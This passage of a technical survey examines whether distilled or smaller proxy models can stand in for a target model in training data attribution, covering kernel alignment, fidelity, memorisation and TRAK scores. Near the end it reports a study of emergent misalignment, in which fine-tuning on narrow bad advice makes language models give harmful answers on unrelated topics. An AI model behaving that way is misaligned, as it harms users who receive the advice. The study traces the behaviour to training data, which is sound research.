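Even two models with the same architecture can have different kernels. *Feature Kernel Distillation* (He and Ozay, 2022) studied the *feature kernel*, the inner products of the representations in a network's last hidden layer, and showed theoretically that a trained network's feature kernel depends heavily on its random starting weights. The feature kernel is one term of the tangent kernel, which sums contributions from all layers. An investigator who guessed the target's architecture correctly should therefore still expect some mismatch, which is one reason TRAK averages over several models.

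In *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) compared the tangent kernels of teachers and students directly. These matrices are very large, so they multiplied both by the same random vectors, with normally distributed entries, and averaged the cosine of the angle between the two results. The value is 1 when one kernel is a positive multiple of the other. In their account, ordinary distillation transfers only per-example knowledge, meaning that the student learns the teacher's answer for each input but receives no direct information about which examples the teacher treats as similar.

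Harutyunyan and colleagues compared ordinary distillation with **online distillation**, in which the student learns from a sequence of checkpoints saved during the teacher's training, one per pass over the data. At each step the student imitates the next checkpoint, so it passes through roughly the same series of functions as the teacher. Online distillation produced students whose tangent kernels were closer to the teacher's than those of ordinary distillation, although the loss had no term that rewarded this.

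In the image experiments, students whose kernels were more similar to their teacher's also had higher test accuracy. How often a student's predictions matched its teacher's on the training set showed no clear relation to accuracy. Output agreement and kernel similarity are therefore different properties in real networks, as they are in the three-point example.

The gain in accuracy from online distillation depended on the pair of models. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a student with the older LeNet design reached 47.3 percent accuracy with labels alone. Ordinary distillation from a ResNet at temperature 4 raised this to 59.9 percent, and online distillation to 66.1 percent. When the student was a smaller ResNet, the two kinds of distillation gave almost the same accuracy, 71.6 and 71.4 percent.

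Harutyunyan and colleagues leave open why online distillation matches the kernels, but the update rule above suggests a partial reason. If two models start with similar outputs and those outputs change in the same way at every step, their kernels must act alike on the loss derivatives that arise during training. Matching only the final function does not constrain how the outputs change along the way. Even when the outputs do change in the same way throughout training, this constrains the kernels only in the directions of those loss derivatives.

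The difficulty in using online distillation for attribution is getting access to the checkpoints. The method needs only their outputs, so a developer could in principle let others query old checkpoints without releasing any weights. Few checkpoints would be needed, since the LeNet student still reached 65.4 percent with one every 16 passes over the data. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, so they did not test whether the closer kernels give better ones.

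*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) reports that ordinary distillation also makes a student's intermediate representations more like its teacher's when both belong to the same architecture family, for example when both are ResNets. Matching the output probabilities had a stronger effect than matching the activations of an earlier layer. This is encouraging mainly for investigators who know the target's architecture family.

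Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*. They trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from labels or from a teacher. On images, the distilled student's feature kernel was closer to the teacher's than the label-trained student's was, and the gap was widest when the students saw only a small part of the teacher's data. On language, they distilled a GPT-type model with 336 million parameters into one with 67 million, and the distilled student's kernel was often further from the teacher's than the label-trained student's was.

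They also computed tangent kernels for one small image network of about 150,000 parameters, distilled into a student of the same design. The alignment followed the same trend as for the feature kernels but was generally lower. Distillation's effect seems strongest in the last layer and weaker in earlier layers, but attribution methods usually take gradients from the whole network.

They found that image students distilled with different random seeds had more similar feature kernels than students trained on labels with different seeds. Distillation may therefore remove some of the variation that He and Ozay describe, which could reduce the noise in TRAK scores and let an investigator use fewer copies of the proxy. However, the scores would still be wrong if all the copies shared the same wrong kernel.

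Lanzillotta and colleagues also show why the alignment isn't guaranteed. Write the last layer of each network as a matrix $W$ acting on features $\phi$. If student $s$ and teacher $t$ give the same logits on two inputs, then

$$\phi_s(x)^\top W_s^\top W_s\,\phi_s(x')=\phi_t(x)^\top W_t^\top W_t\,\phi_t(x')$$

The feature kernels would be equal if both matrices were orthogonal, because the matrices would then cancel, but in general they are not even square. An image classifier usually has many more features than classes, so its last layer discards most directions in feature space, and the two networks can differ in those directions without changing their outputs. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that training may partly reduce this difference, because in well-trained classifiers the features of each class tend to cluster around a single point aligned with the last layer's weights. This may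 not happen in language models, which have far more tokens than classifiers have classes.

These similarity measures are also an imperfect guide to influence. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* and Lanzillotta and colleagues use *centred kernel alignment*, which removes the averages from two kernels and measures how closely the remainders align. In the three-point example, A has the tangent kernel $xx'$ and B has $1+xx'$. Centring removes the constant, so the alignment is exactly 1, even though removing $(1,2)$ changes A's prediction by −1 and B's by −5. Harutyunyan and colleagues' measure, which does not centre the kernels, gives about 0.55 for the same pair.

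Neither measure quite captures the quantity that TRAK uses. Both give most weight to the directions in which the gradients are largest. TRAK multiplies by the inverse of the Gram matrix, which cancels these differences in size, so directions with small gradients count as much as the others. Two models could therefore have very similar tangent kernels and still differ in TRAK's kernel term.

Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this gap in their experiments. Distillation brought the proxies' output distributions on test data closer to the target's but barely changed the quality of the attributions. They conclude that for models with different structures, more similar outputs do not necessarily mean better-aligned gradients.

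### Context attribution needs only the outputs

*Context attribution* is a related task for which the simple argument does work. It estimates how much each part of a prompt contributed to a language model's answer. Suppose a user gives the model three documents and a question. To score one document, the investigator deletes it from the prompt and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls:

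$$\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{full prompt})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt without the document})$$

Both terms in the score are outputs of the same trained model, so computing it requires no retraining or gradients. A proxy that matches the target's outputs on both prompts therefore gives exactly the same score, whatever its architecture or kernel.

An approximate copy also works, because if the proxy's log-probabilities are within $\delta$ of the target's on every prompt, its scores are within $2\delta$ of the target's. There is no such guarantee for training influence, because A and B have identical outputs on every input but their influences differ by 4.

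For context attribution, the proxy must match the target on edited prompts as well as ordinary ones. A prompt with its key document missing may be unlike anything in the distillation data, so the proxy may answer it differently from the target. An investigator who can query the target for log-probabilities can check this by running some of the edited prompts on it. The same investigator could run all of them on the target, so the proxy is a way to reduce the number of queries.

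## What a distilled student takes over from its teacher

A proxy that matches the target's outputs gives correct scores for context attribution and correct residuals for training data attribution. A distilled proxy therefore needs high *fidelity*, meaning that its outputs closely match its teacher's. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a student that corrects one of its teacher's mistakes becomes more accurate but matches the teacher less closely.

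### Measuring fidelity

Stanton and colleagues use two measures. With $p_t$ and $p_s$ for the probabilities that teacher and student assign on each of $n$ inputs, they are

$$\text{top-1 agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j p_t(j\mid x_i)=\arg\max_j p_s(j\mid x_i)\big]$$

$$\text{predictive KL}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,p_s(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)$$

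Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same class first. Predictive KL also depends on the probabilities of the less likely classes. In the earlier cat photograph example, the target and the half-trained proxy agree on the top class, but their KL divergence at $T=1$ is 0.11, mostly because the proxy gives "dog" too little probability. TRAK's scores depend on the full probabilities, so predictive KL is more relevant to a proxy, although the studies below mostly report agreement.

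Both measures need a control, because two accurate models agree on most inputs even if neither has learned from the other. A model with 75 percent accuracy agrees with a 95 percent accurate model on at least 70 percent of inputs, while a model with 55 percent accuracy agrees with it on at most 60 percent. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled a second student from an independently trained teacher and measured its agreement with the original teacher. The second student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the first student did. The same control would show how much of the similarity between Zhang and colleagues' distilled proxies and their target is specific to that target.

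### Why students fall short

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues found that fidelity varied greatly with the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they trained a small LeNet-5 network on only 200 images, so that it would make enough mistakes for agreement to be informative. They then distilled it into an identical network, using up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99 percent of test images. With a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80 percent, even though the student again had the same design as its teacher and so had the capacity to match it exactly.

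A distilled student might differ from its teacher for either of two reasons. The distillation data might not fully determine the teacher's function, so a student could match the teacher on all of it and still differ elsewhere. Or training might fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on that data.

More varied data helped only a little. With an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, the student agreed with the teacher on 86 percent of test images under the best scheme for altering and mixing the training images, compared with 84.5 percent under ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Distilling on images that the teacher had not trained on gave at most about 85 percent agreement.

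The evidence for a failure of optimisation was stronger. A ResNet-20 student matched an identical teacher on only 79 percent of its own distillation data after 300 passes, and on 83 percent after 5,000 passes. A perfect solution certainly exists here, because the student could take on the teacher's weights. Stanton and colleagues tested how close to that solution a student must start, by mixing the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ with random weights $\theta_r$:

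$$\theta_s=\lambda\,\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

Up to $\lambda=0.25$, training ended at a worse solution with low agreement. From $\lambda=0.375$ upwards, the student reached nearly 100 percent agreement. Starting from the weights that the teacher had *before* training made no difference to agreement on test images, which was 77.1 percent, compared with 77.2 percent from an unrelated random start.

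Only a developer can use this head start, for instance to build a proxy out of the target itself, because an outsider doesn't have the target's final weights. Targets fine-tuned from a public checkpoint may be an exception. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so a student that starts from the same checkpoint may start close enough to the target. Stanton and colleagues tested only teachers trained from random weights, so their results don't cover this case.

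Low agreement between student and teacher on test images also affects some parts of an attribution score less than others. TRAK computes its residuals on the training examples, where a ResNet-56 student distilled with ordinary crops and flips almost always predicted the same top class as its teacher. The errors would then mainly affect the part of the score computed from the test example whose output the investigator wants to explain.

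### Fidelity, accuracy and the amount of data

Lanzillotta and colleagues repeated the agreement measurements with students trained on only part of the teacher's data. Agreement never reached 100 percent, but the more distillation increased it over training on labels, the more accuracy also improved. With a tenth of the teacher's data on CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35 to 61 percent. The gain shrank to about 9 points with 40 percent of the data and to 2 points with all of it.

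The half-datasets that TRAK uses fall between the last two cases, so a proxy distilled on half of the data should gain several points. Part of that gain may come from information that the teacher leaks about the other half.

In language models, a student's accuracy is a poor guide to its fidelity to the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 series into smaller ones and compared the students' final answers with their teachers' on mathematics and commonsense questions. Small Qwen students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5 percent of the problems in one arithmetic set. These problems are easy, so the high agreement may mostly reflect both models answering correctly.

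Agreement between teacher and student was statistically significantly correlated with student accuracy on only two of six mathematics sets, and both correlations were negative (−0.63 and −0.37). Ramesh and colleagues also measured the word overlap between the teacher's and student's written reasoning. Distillation increased the overlap relative to ordinary fine-tuning, but students with more overlap were not reliably more accurate. An investigator therefore has to judge a proxy's fidelity by comparing its outputs directly with the target's, rather than from its benchmark scores.

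### Which examples a distilled language model memorises

Attribution concerns individual training examples, so high average fidelity is not enough if a student responds quite differently from its teacher to a few of them. Memorisation offers one way to check for such differences. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family on a million passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. They then trained two copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages. One learned from the text itself, as a proxy trained from scratch would. The other learned only from the large model's output probabilities, with forward KL at a temperature of 2.

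In a test for memorisation, each model received the first 50 tokens of a training passage and continued it with the most likely token at each step. A passage counted as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. The teacher had memorised 0.33 percent of the passages, the fine-tuned small model 0.17 percent and the distilled student 0.07 percent. The student nevertheless predicted new text slightly better than the fine-tuned model, with a loss of 2.85 against 2.87.

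The overlaps matter more for attribution than the totals. The percentages in this table follow from the paper's counts.

| 1.4-billion-parameter model | Passages memorised | Also memorised by the teacher | Share of the teacher's 3,327 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the text | 1,698 | 1,372 (81%) | 41% |
| Distilled from the teacher | 706 | 694 (98%) | 21% |

If the distilled student has memorised a passage, the teacher almost certainly has too. But the student has memorised only a fifth of the passages the teacher has, while the fine-tuned model has memorised twice as many of them.

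Most of the gap between the teacher and both small models comes from size. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher memorised and the fine-tuned model did not, which suggests that distillation does not pass on a teacher's particular memories. The student also failed to memorise 696 passages that both the teacher and the fine-tuned model had memorised. Random variation between runs does not explain this loss, because across three runs of each small model, 494 passages were memorised in every fine-tuned run and in no distilled run.

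Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduced memorisation to the training objective. On the 696 passages, the teacher is confident at every step. The fine-tuned model spreads its predictions over many tokens but still gives the correct text a high probability, because ordinary training counts only the probability of the actual next token. The distilled student is also uncertain, but its training loss allows a flatter distribution when it can't match the teacher's confidence. Zhang and colleagues kept a weight of 0.1 on the label loss for their language-model proxies, which may therefore have memorised somewhat more than this student.

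The pattern held under looser and stricter definitions of memorisation and in two other model families. The memorisation rates for the teacher, fine-tuned model and student were 8.9, 0.40 and 0.09 percent in OLMo-2, and 3.45, 0.86 and 0.26 percent in Qwen-3. Of the passages these students memorised, 13 percent in OLMo-2 and 27 percent in Qwen-3 were ones that the teacher had memorised but the fine-tuned model had not, compared with under 3 percent in Pythia. Even so, these rates imply that the student in every family memorised less than 3 percent of all the passages that the teacher had memorised but the fine-tuned model had not.

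Image generators show a similar drop. In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) distilled diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, into students that need only one step or a few. They trained the teachers on so few pictures that the teachers copied some of them. With 3,000 training pictures, 4.88 percent of the teacher's images were near-copies by a pixel-based measure, compared with 0.01 percent of the student's, at comparable image quality. The students copied less even though they started from pretrained diffusion weights. But a one-step generator does a different task from its teacher, so this result bears less directly on proxies than the Pythia experiment does.

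### Temperature, generated text and model families

Borkar and colleagues found that raising the distillation temperature reduced memorisation further, but Jagielski and colleagues found that it increased leakage about the teacher's other training examples. Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of information. A higher temperature shifts probability from the most likely token, which a model needs to reproduce a passage, to less likely tokens, whose probabilities contain a little information about other training examples. For a proxy, a lower temperature should therefore preserve more verbatim memorisation and leak less about excluded data. Neither group computed attribution scores, so the effect on those is unknown.

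Many closed models return only text, but an investigator can still distil from them by training the student on text the teacher generates. Researchers call this hard or sequence-level distillation. Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the next 206, and trained a student on the results. This student also memorised 0.07 percent of the original passages, but it inherited 50 of the 1,955 teacher-specific ones instead of 18. A likely reason is that any passage the teacher reproduces becomes part of the student's training data. For passages the teacher hasn't memorised, the student trains on a different continuation instead of the original, which makes it an odd choice for measuring the original's influence.

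A proxy from the wrong architecture family may memorise entirely different examples. Within the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model also memorised 96 percent of what a 1-billion-parameter model memorised. But when Borkar and colleagues trained small Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same data, they found no memorised passages in common between any two families, and they found none between the large models either.

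That zero is suspiciously low, because at the rates reported for the OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 teachers, two models that memorised passages independently would share about 3,000 out of a million by chance. The families divide text into tokens differently, so a 50-token opening ends at a different place in each, and the test may not have compared the same stretches of text. Each family also predicted the passages that the others had memorised poorly, which is evidence of a real difference between families. The size of that difference is uncertain, but it is a reason for caution in settings 3 and 4, where the investigator has to guess the family.

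### Students that inherit more

Machine translation gives a different result. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compares students trained on a larger model's translations with models of the same size trained on the original ones. The students reproduced the original translations word for word 3.4 percent more often. Among the translations they reproduced, the share that they could produce from three-quarters of the source sentence or less was 57 percent higher. Both figures were below the teacher's, but the students' increases over the same-size models are surprising because the students had seen only 18 percent of the original translations, the ones the teacher had reproduced word for word.

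Training on generated text does not by itself explain the disagreement, because the Pythia student trained that way also memorised less than the fine-tuned model. The translation models started from random weights and learned from 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, while the Pythia models were already pretrained. No experiment has shown which of these differences matters.

The relative size of teacher and student may also matter. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small Transformer on modular addition and stopped when it had memorised its examples but not yet learned the rule. Students of the same design, trained at a temperature of 10 on a large enough share of those examples, answered all the rest correctly but failed on sums the teacher had never seen, so they had copied what the teacher memorised without learning the rule. In the Pythia experiment, the teacher had more than eight times as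 many parameters as the student, which is closer to the usual setup for a proxy.

A student can also retain traces of the teacher's training examples without reciting them. Jagielski and colleagues measured how accurately an attacker could tell whether the teacher had trained on a given picture, using either the teacher or a student. Accuracy was lower on average with the student, but for 5 percent of the pictures it fell by less than 8 percentage points. Pictures that were easier to detect from the teacher also tended to be easier to detect from the student.

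These traces are a problem for attribution because they reach the student through the teacher's outputs on other pictures. A score computed on the finished student holds those outputs fixed, so it doesn't count the traces they carry.

### Leave-one-out scores after distillation

Reciting a passage shows that a model has stored it, but not what would happen if a developer removed it. Work on image classifiers comes closer to influence by measuring memorisation as a leave-one-out effect. The score of a training example $(x,y)$ is

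$$\mathrm{mem}(x,y)=P(\text{correct on }x\mid\text{trained with }(x,y))-P(\text{correct on }x\mid\text{trained without }(x,y))$$

The memorisation score measures an example's influence on itself, using accuracy instead of loss. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated this score on standard image collections and found that examples near 0 are typical of their class, while those near 1 are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing the memorised examples also noticeably changed accuracy on test images, so they influence predictions on other examples too.

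Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, estimated these scores for distilled students on CIFAR-100. They trained models on 400 random subsets, each with 70 percent of the data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. The teachers were ResNet-110s, the students were smaller ResNets, and each student trained on the same subset as its teacher.

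Distillation lowered the average memorisation score. Distilled students did worse than label-trained students on examples they had trained on and better on examples they had not. Scores fell most for examples that a label-trained student memorised strongly, especially when the teacher was much larger than the student. Scores that were already low hardly changed.

Lukasik and colleagues also tracked each example's memorisation score across networks of increasing depth. For 17.5 percent of all examples, scores were higher in larger networks than in smaller ones, and many of these pictures were ambiguous or mislabelled. This group made up 97 percent of the examples whose scores fell under distillation into a ResNet-32. The examples that a small distilled student memorises less are therefore the ones a large target is most likely to memorise. Engineers who use attribution to find mislabelled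 data would be looking for these examples.

Dankers and Raunak found a similar result in their translation study. They estimated how much training on each sentence pair raised the teacher's probability for its translation. Pairs with a large effect on the teacher were not especially common among those the students reproduced.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) disputes what the score measures, arguing that it mainly reflects whether a model can generalise to an example it hasn't seen. The distilled students' scores did fall partly because the students generalised better to unseen examples. The distinction between memorisation and generalisation matters little for attribution, because removing the example changes the student less in either case.

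These experiments also favored distillation, because the teacher was retrained without the example. If an outsider used a fixed teacher, the information it leaks about excluded examples would probably shrink the measured effect further.

### How lost memorisation distorts a score

A student that has not memorised an example doesn't necessarily score it too low, as the least-squares formula from the previous section shows. For a model with residual $e$ and leverage $h$ on an example, removing that example changes the prediction on it by $he/(1-h)$ in size. Suppose the target has memorised an example, with $h=0.9$ and $e=0.1$, and the student has not, with $h=0.3$ and $e=0.5$.

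| | Error with the example | Error without it | Effect of removal | Kernel × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Student | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Compared with the target, the student fits the example less well when trained on it and predicts it better when trained without it, as in the CIFAR-100 experiments. The true effect of removing the example is less than a quarter as large for the student as for the target. But TRAK leaves out the denominator $1-h$, so the student's score is higher than the target's. This omission usually has little effect, but matters most for strongly memorised examples, where the leverage $h$ is close to 1.

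The proxy should be more reliable on examples that both it and the target have memorised. Borkar and colleagues took the 706 passages that their student had memorised out of its training data, then distilled a new student from the same teacher, which had trained on all 706. The new student memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706. Whether a student memorises such passages therefore depends on its own training data, and an attribution score tries to estimate this dependence.

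An investigator who can query a target language model can test whether the proxy has memorized the same training passage by giving both models the opening of the passage and comparing their continuations. If only the target reproduces the passage, the proxy's score for it deserves little trust, and a proxy trained from scratch may work better.

Predicting which passages a student will memorise is harder before distillation. Using only how well the text compresses and how well the teacher predicts it, Borkar and colleagues could almost perfectly distinguish the passages their student would memorise from a random sample of others. But no model would have memorised most of those others. When they tried to separate the passages the student memorised from those that only the fine-tuned model memorised, the teacher's predictions gave an AUC of 0.745, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

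## How well proxies work without any signal from the target

Distillation requires queries to the target, and the student often memorises fewer unusual examples than a model trained on the labels. It is therefore worth using only if it gives better attributions than a proxy trained on the data alone. Such a proxy works well when it closely resembles the target, but its performance is much less certain otherwise.

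### Language models trained on ten datasets

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether a change of training data affects small and large language models in the same way. Six of their ten datasets came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The other four consisted of web text that algorithms had picked as likely to help or harm a model on a given task. On each dataset they trained a reference model with 760 million parameters and proxies with as few as 40 million. They also trained smaller models on less text, so the smallest proxy had 19 times fewer parameters than the reference but used 370 times less compute.

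They then compared the losses of proxy and reference across the ten datasets. For a 57-million-parameter proxy, which used 175 times less compute than the reference, Khaddaj and colleagues report these values of $R^2$, the share of the variation in the reference's loss that a linear fit on the proxy's loss explains:

| Test set | Content | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the right continuation of a passage | 0.99 |
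| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a narrative | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Text from the web, books and other sources | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given Wikipedia passage | 0.65 |

The smallest proxy still tracked the reference well on four of the six test sets, but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

A proxy can be informative even if it is bad at the task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, small proxies did no better than guessing, yet their losses correlated strongly with the reference model's. Accuracy changes only when the correct answer overtakes the others, whereas the loss reflects any change in its probability. Better data might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.23 in a small model and from 0.40 to 0.55 in a large one. The small model would still choose wrongly, but both models' losses would fall.

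Comparing whole datasets is an easier test than attribution. A model trained on Markdown files will probably predict web text worse than one trained on web pages, whatever its size. With only ten points, a few such extremes can produce a high $R^2$. Attribution requires ranking examples within one dataset, where the differences are much smaller.

In another experiment that comes closer to this, they used TRAK on proxies with 125 million to 760 million parameters to score 80 million text samples by how much each would help on SQuAD or LAMBADA, then trained the reference on the best-scoring samples. Every proxy's selections clearly beat a random selection, but the benefit started to shrink once the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference's. Small proxies therefore seem less reliable for scoring individual samples than the loss correlations suggest.

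Nearly all the compute in this experiment went into scoring, because TRAK needs a gradient for every sample. Training the 125-million-parameter proxy took less than half a percent of the total. Even if distillation doubled the compute for training, the total would barely change.

### Image classifiers of different widths

For images, Khaddaj and colleagues measured the LDS itself. They varied the width of a ResNet-18 (the number of channels in each layer). At each width, they trained eight networks, computed TRAK scores, and tested how well the scores predicted the outputs of the widest network after retraining.

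On ImageNet, the widest network's own scores gave an LDS of 0.21, and the narrowest proxy's scores gave 0.19. The paper describes this proxy as 1,000 times smaller, but the parameter counts, 181 million and 0.24 million, give a ratio closer to 750. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the widest network had 714 million parameters, and the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller.

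They also directly compared the effects of removing data, without relying on the accuracy of attribution scores. For each of four test pictures, they removed various groups of training images, such as some of the most influential or most similar ones, and retrained two networks, one with 64 times as many parameters as the other. The two networks' margins, which measure how strongly they favour the correct class, had a nearly linear relationship. Four pictures are a small sample, but this is good evidence that width alone changes influence very little.

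However, the conditions were favourable, because all the networks had the same depth and training settings. Khaddaj and colleagues also used µP, a scaling method that lets the same settings work at every width and makes the outputs converge as the networks grow. An outsider who has to guess the target's depth and training settings can't reproduce these conditions. Zhang and colleagues found much lower scores for proxies with a different design.

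Khaddaj and colleagues also left out TRAK's residual factor, $1-p$, because many networks are so confident on their training images that the factor brings many examples' scores close to zero. Omitting the factor did not lower the LDS and often raised it. This weakens the case for distillation, because the residuals are the part of a score that distillation is certain to correct by matching the target's outputs.

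Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better attribution methods might show a different trade-off between proxy size and quality, since even the widest network's own scores reached an LDS of only 0.21. A rough calculation shows how large a gap between proxy and target a weak method could hide. Suppose the LDS behaves like an ordinary correlation and is low because TRAK's predictions contain random error. The variance of the predictions is then $1/0.21^2\approx 22.7$ times the variance of the true signal for the widest network, and $1/0.19^2\approx 27.7$ times for the narrowest proxy. If the proxy simply adds an independent error of its own, that error has about five times the variance of the signal. With an otherwise perfect method, the target's own scores would reach an LDS of 1 and the proxy's only $1/\sqrt{1+5}\approx 0.41$.

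If the proxy instead lowers every correlation by the same 10 percent, it would reach a correlation of 0.9 with a perfect method. The published figures fit both possibilities. The randomness of retraining also causes some of the shortfall, so the hidden gap would be smaller than in the first calculation.

Repeating the comparison with a more accurate method would help settle this. *STRIDE* (2026) reports a higher LDS than earlier methods on pretrained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Scores in this setting are still low, and one earlier method reached only about 0.07.

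Investigators can also save compute by using less data. Shree, Lei and colleagues (2024) propose Proxima, which trains a simpler model on a subset of the training examples, then computes influence with that model and subset. In tests on eight models, it did better in most cases than FastIF and Scaling-Up, two earlier tools for fast influence analysis. Using only a subset may be acceptable for finding the causes of an error, but it would be a problem for someone who has to pay every contributor of data.

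### Attribution before training

Some of the information in attribution scores is present before the model is trained. Zhang and colleagues computed scores on networks with random weights and compared them with the outputs of trained networks of the same design. They used two simple models on handwritten digits and a ResNet-9 that distinguishes cats from dogs.

On untrained networks, TRAK's LDS was clearly above zero, and averaging over more networks raised it. Influence functions and TracIn also did better than chance, though less well than TRAK. Representer point selection, which compares features in a network's last hidden layer, was close to random. In another test, a tenth of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples were flipped, and TRAK's scores on untrained networks picked out the flipped labels better than chance.

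TRAK's formula explains how even an untrained network's scores can reflect the labels and the similarity of pictures. With two classes, its output function is the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong one, so changing a picture's label from cat to dog reverses the sign of the function and of its gradient. Two similar pictures therefore tend to get a positive score if their labels match and a negative score if they differ. The architecture determines which pictures count as similar, because it determines how the gradients depend on the input. The residuals add almost no information, since an untrained network typically gives both classes a probability near one half.

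Averaging over many random networks removes the effects of particular starting weights, so the result depends only on the architecture, how the weights are drawn, and the data. Distillation therefore doesn't supply this part of the signal, because a proxy with the target's architecture already has it before distillation and a proxy with a different architecture still lacks it afterward.

Beating chance is a weak test, however, because a simple search for similar pictures with the same label might also pass it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their scores with such a search.

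For language models, they computed TRAK scores for WikiText-2 with the public GPT-2 checkpoint, before any fine-tuning on that dataset, and tested the scores against fine-tuned GPT-2 models. The LDS was 0.1821, compared with 0.1613 for scores computed with a fine-tuned GPT-2. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.1689 for the fine-tuned model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but fine-tuning did not improve the LDS.

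They also used each set of scores to select 60 percent of the training examples and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each selection. The two selections gave similar losses on the evaluation data, and both did better than a random selection.

One possible reason is that every fine-tuned model starts from this checkpoint. The checkpoint's gradients show which way each example first pushes the weights, and if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, that direction may remain a good guide. After fine-tuning, the gradients also depend on which examples the model already fits well.

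This result sets a strong baseline for distillation. An outsider who knows which public checkpoint a developer fine-tuned can compute scores without training anything or querying the target. However, the result doesn't show that architecture and data alone are enough for a language model, because the public GPT-2 had already learned a great deal from other text.

### When small proxies mislead

The training settings of a proxy can change its conclusions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on two versions of the same web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of the two versions. Their explanation starts from the change in validation loss after one training step with learning rate $\eta$:

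$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla\ell^\top H\,\nabla\ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss and $H$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The first term is the gradient inner product that TracIn uses, and the second depends on curvature. At ordinary learning rates, the curvature term can outweigh a difference in the first term and reverse the ranking.

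Wang and colleagues therefore trained the proxies with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. Across 23 datasets, the proxies' rank correlation with fully tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95. A proxy trained this way stays close to its starting weights, which fits the finding that gradients from before fine-tuning are informative. But these experiments also rank whole datasets, and their target is a model tuned separately for each dataset.

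For individual examples, the evidence from separately pretrained models is mixed. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a language model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families on the same bad advice and scored each example's influence on the harmful answers. On car advice, the scores from most pairs of models had rank correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

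Retraining OLMo 3 7B without the fifth of the data that its own scores ranked highest reduced its share of harmful answers on career advice from 45 to about 40 percent. Removing the lowest-ranked fifth instead raised the share to almost 55 percent. Scores from other models usually produced a smaller gap between the two results. Models from the same family did not agree consistently better than models from different families, so for this behaviour, knowing the target's family may not be enough to choose a good proxy.

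Part of the disagreement may arise because Paulo and colleagues computed the scores from answers that the fine-tuned model had generated, and these answers may have differed between models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same questions and target answers for every model and found stronger agreement within a family. It looked for the examples that most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, ranking 64,000 examples for each model and taking the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600. The OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters shared 41.5 percent of their top groups and 49.5 percent of their bottom groups, compared with 2.5 percent expected by chance.

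The exception was Gemma 3 4B, whose bottom group shared 12.5 to 15.2 percent of its examples with the *top* groups of the other three models. A proxy for this model could therefore get the sign of an influence wrong. Luo and colleagues suggest differences in pretraining data as a possible cause.

They then used the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking to choose examples for three other models and replaced the answers in those examples. This generally changed the models' behaviour more than replacing answers in random examples did. But deleting examples or giving them more weight had no reliable effect, even when they used a model's own ranking. The small model's ranking helped identify examples where replacing the answer would change behaviour, but this is weaker evidence that it could predict the effect of removing data.

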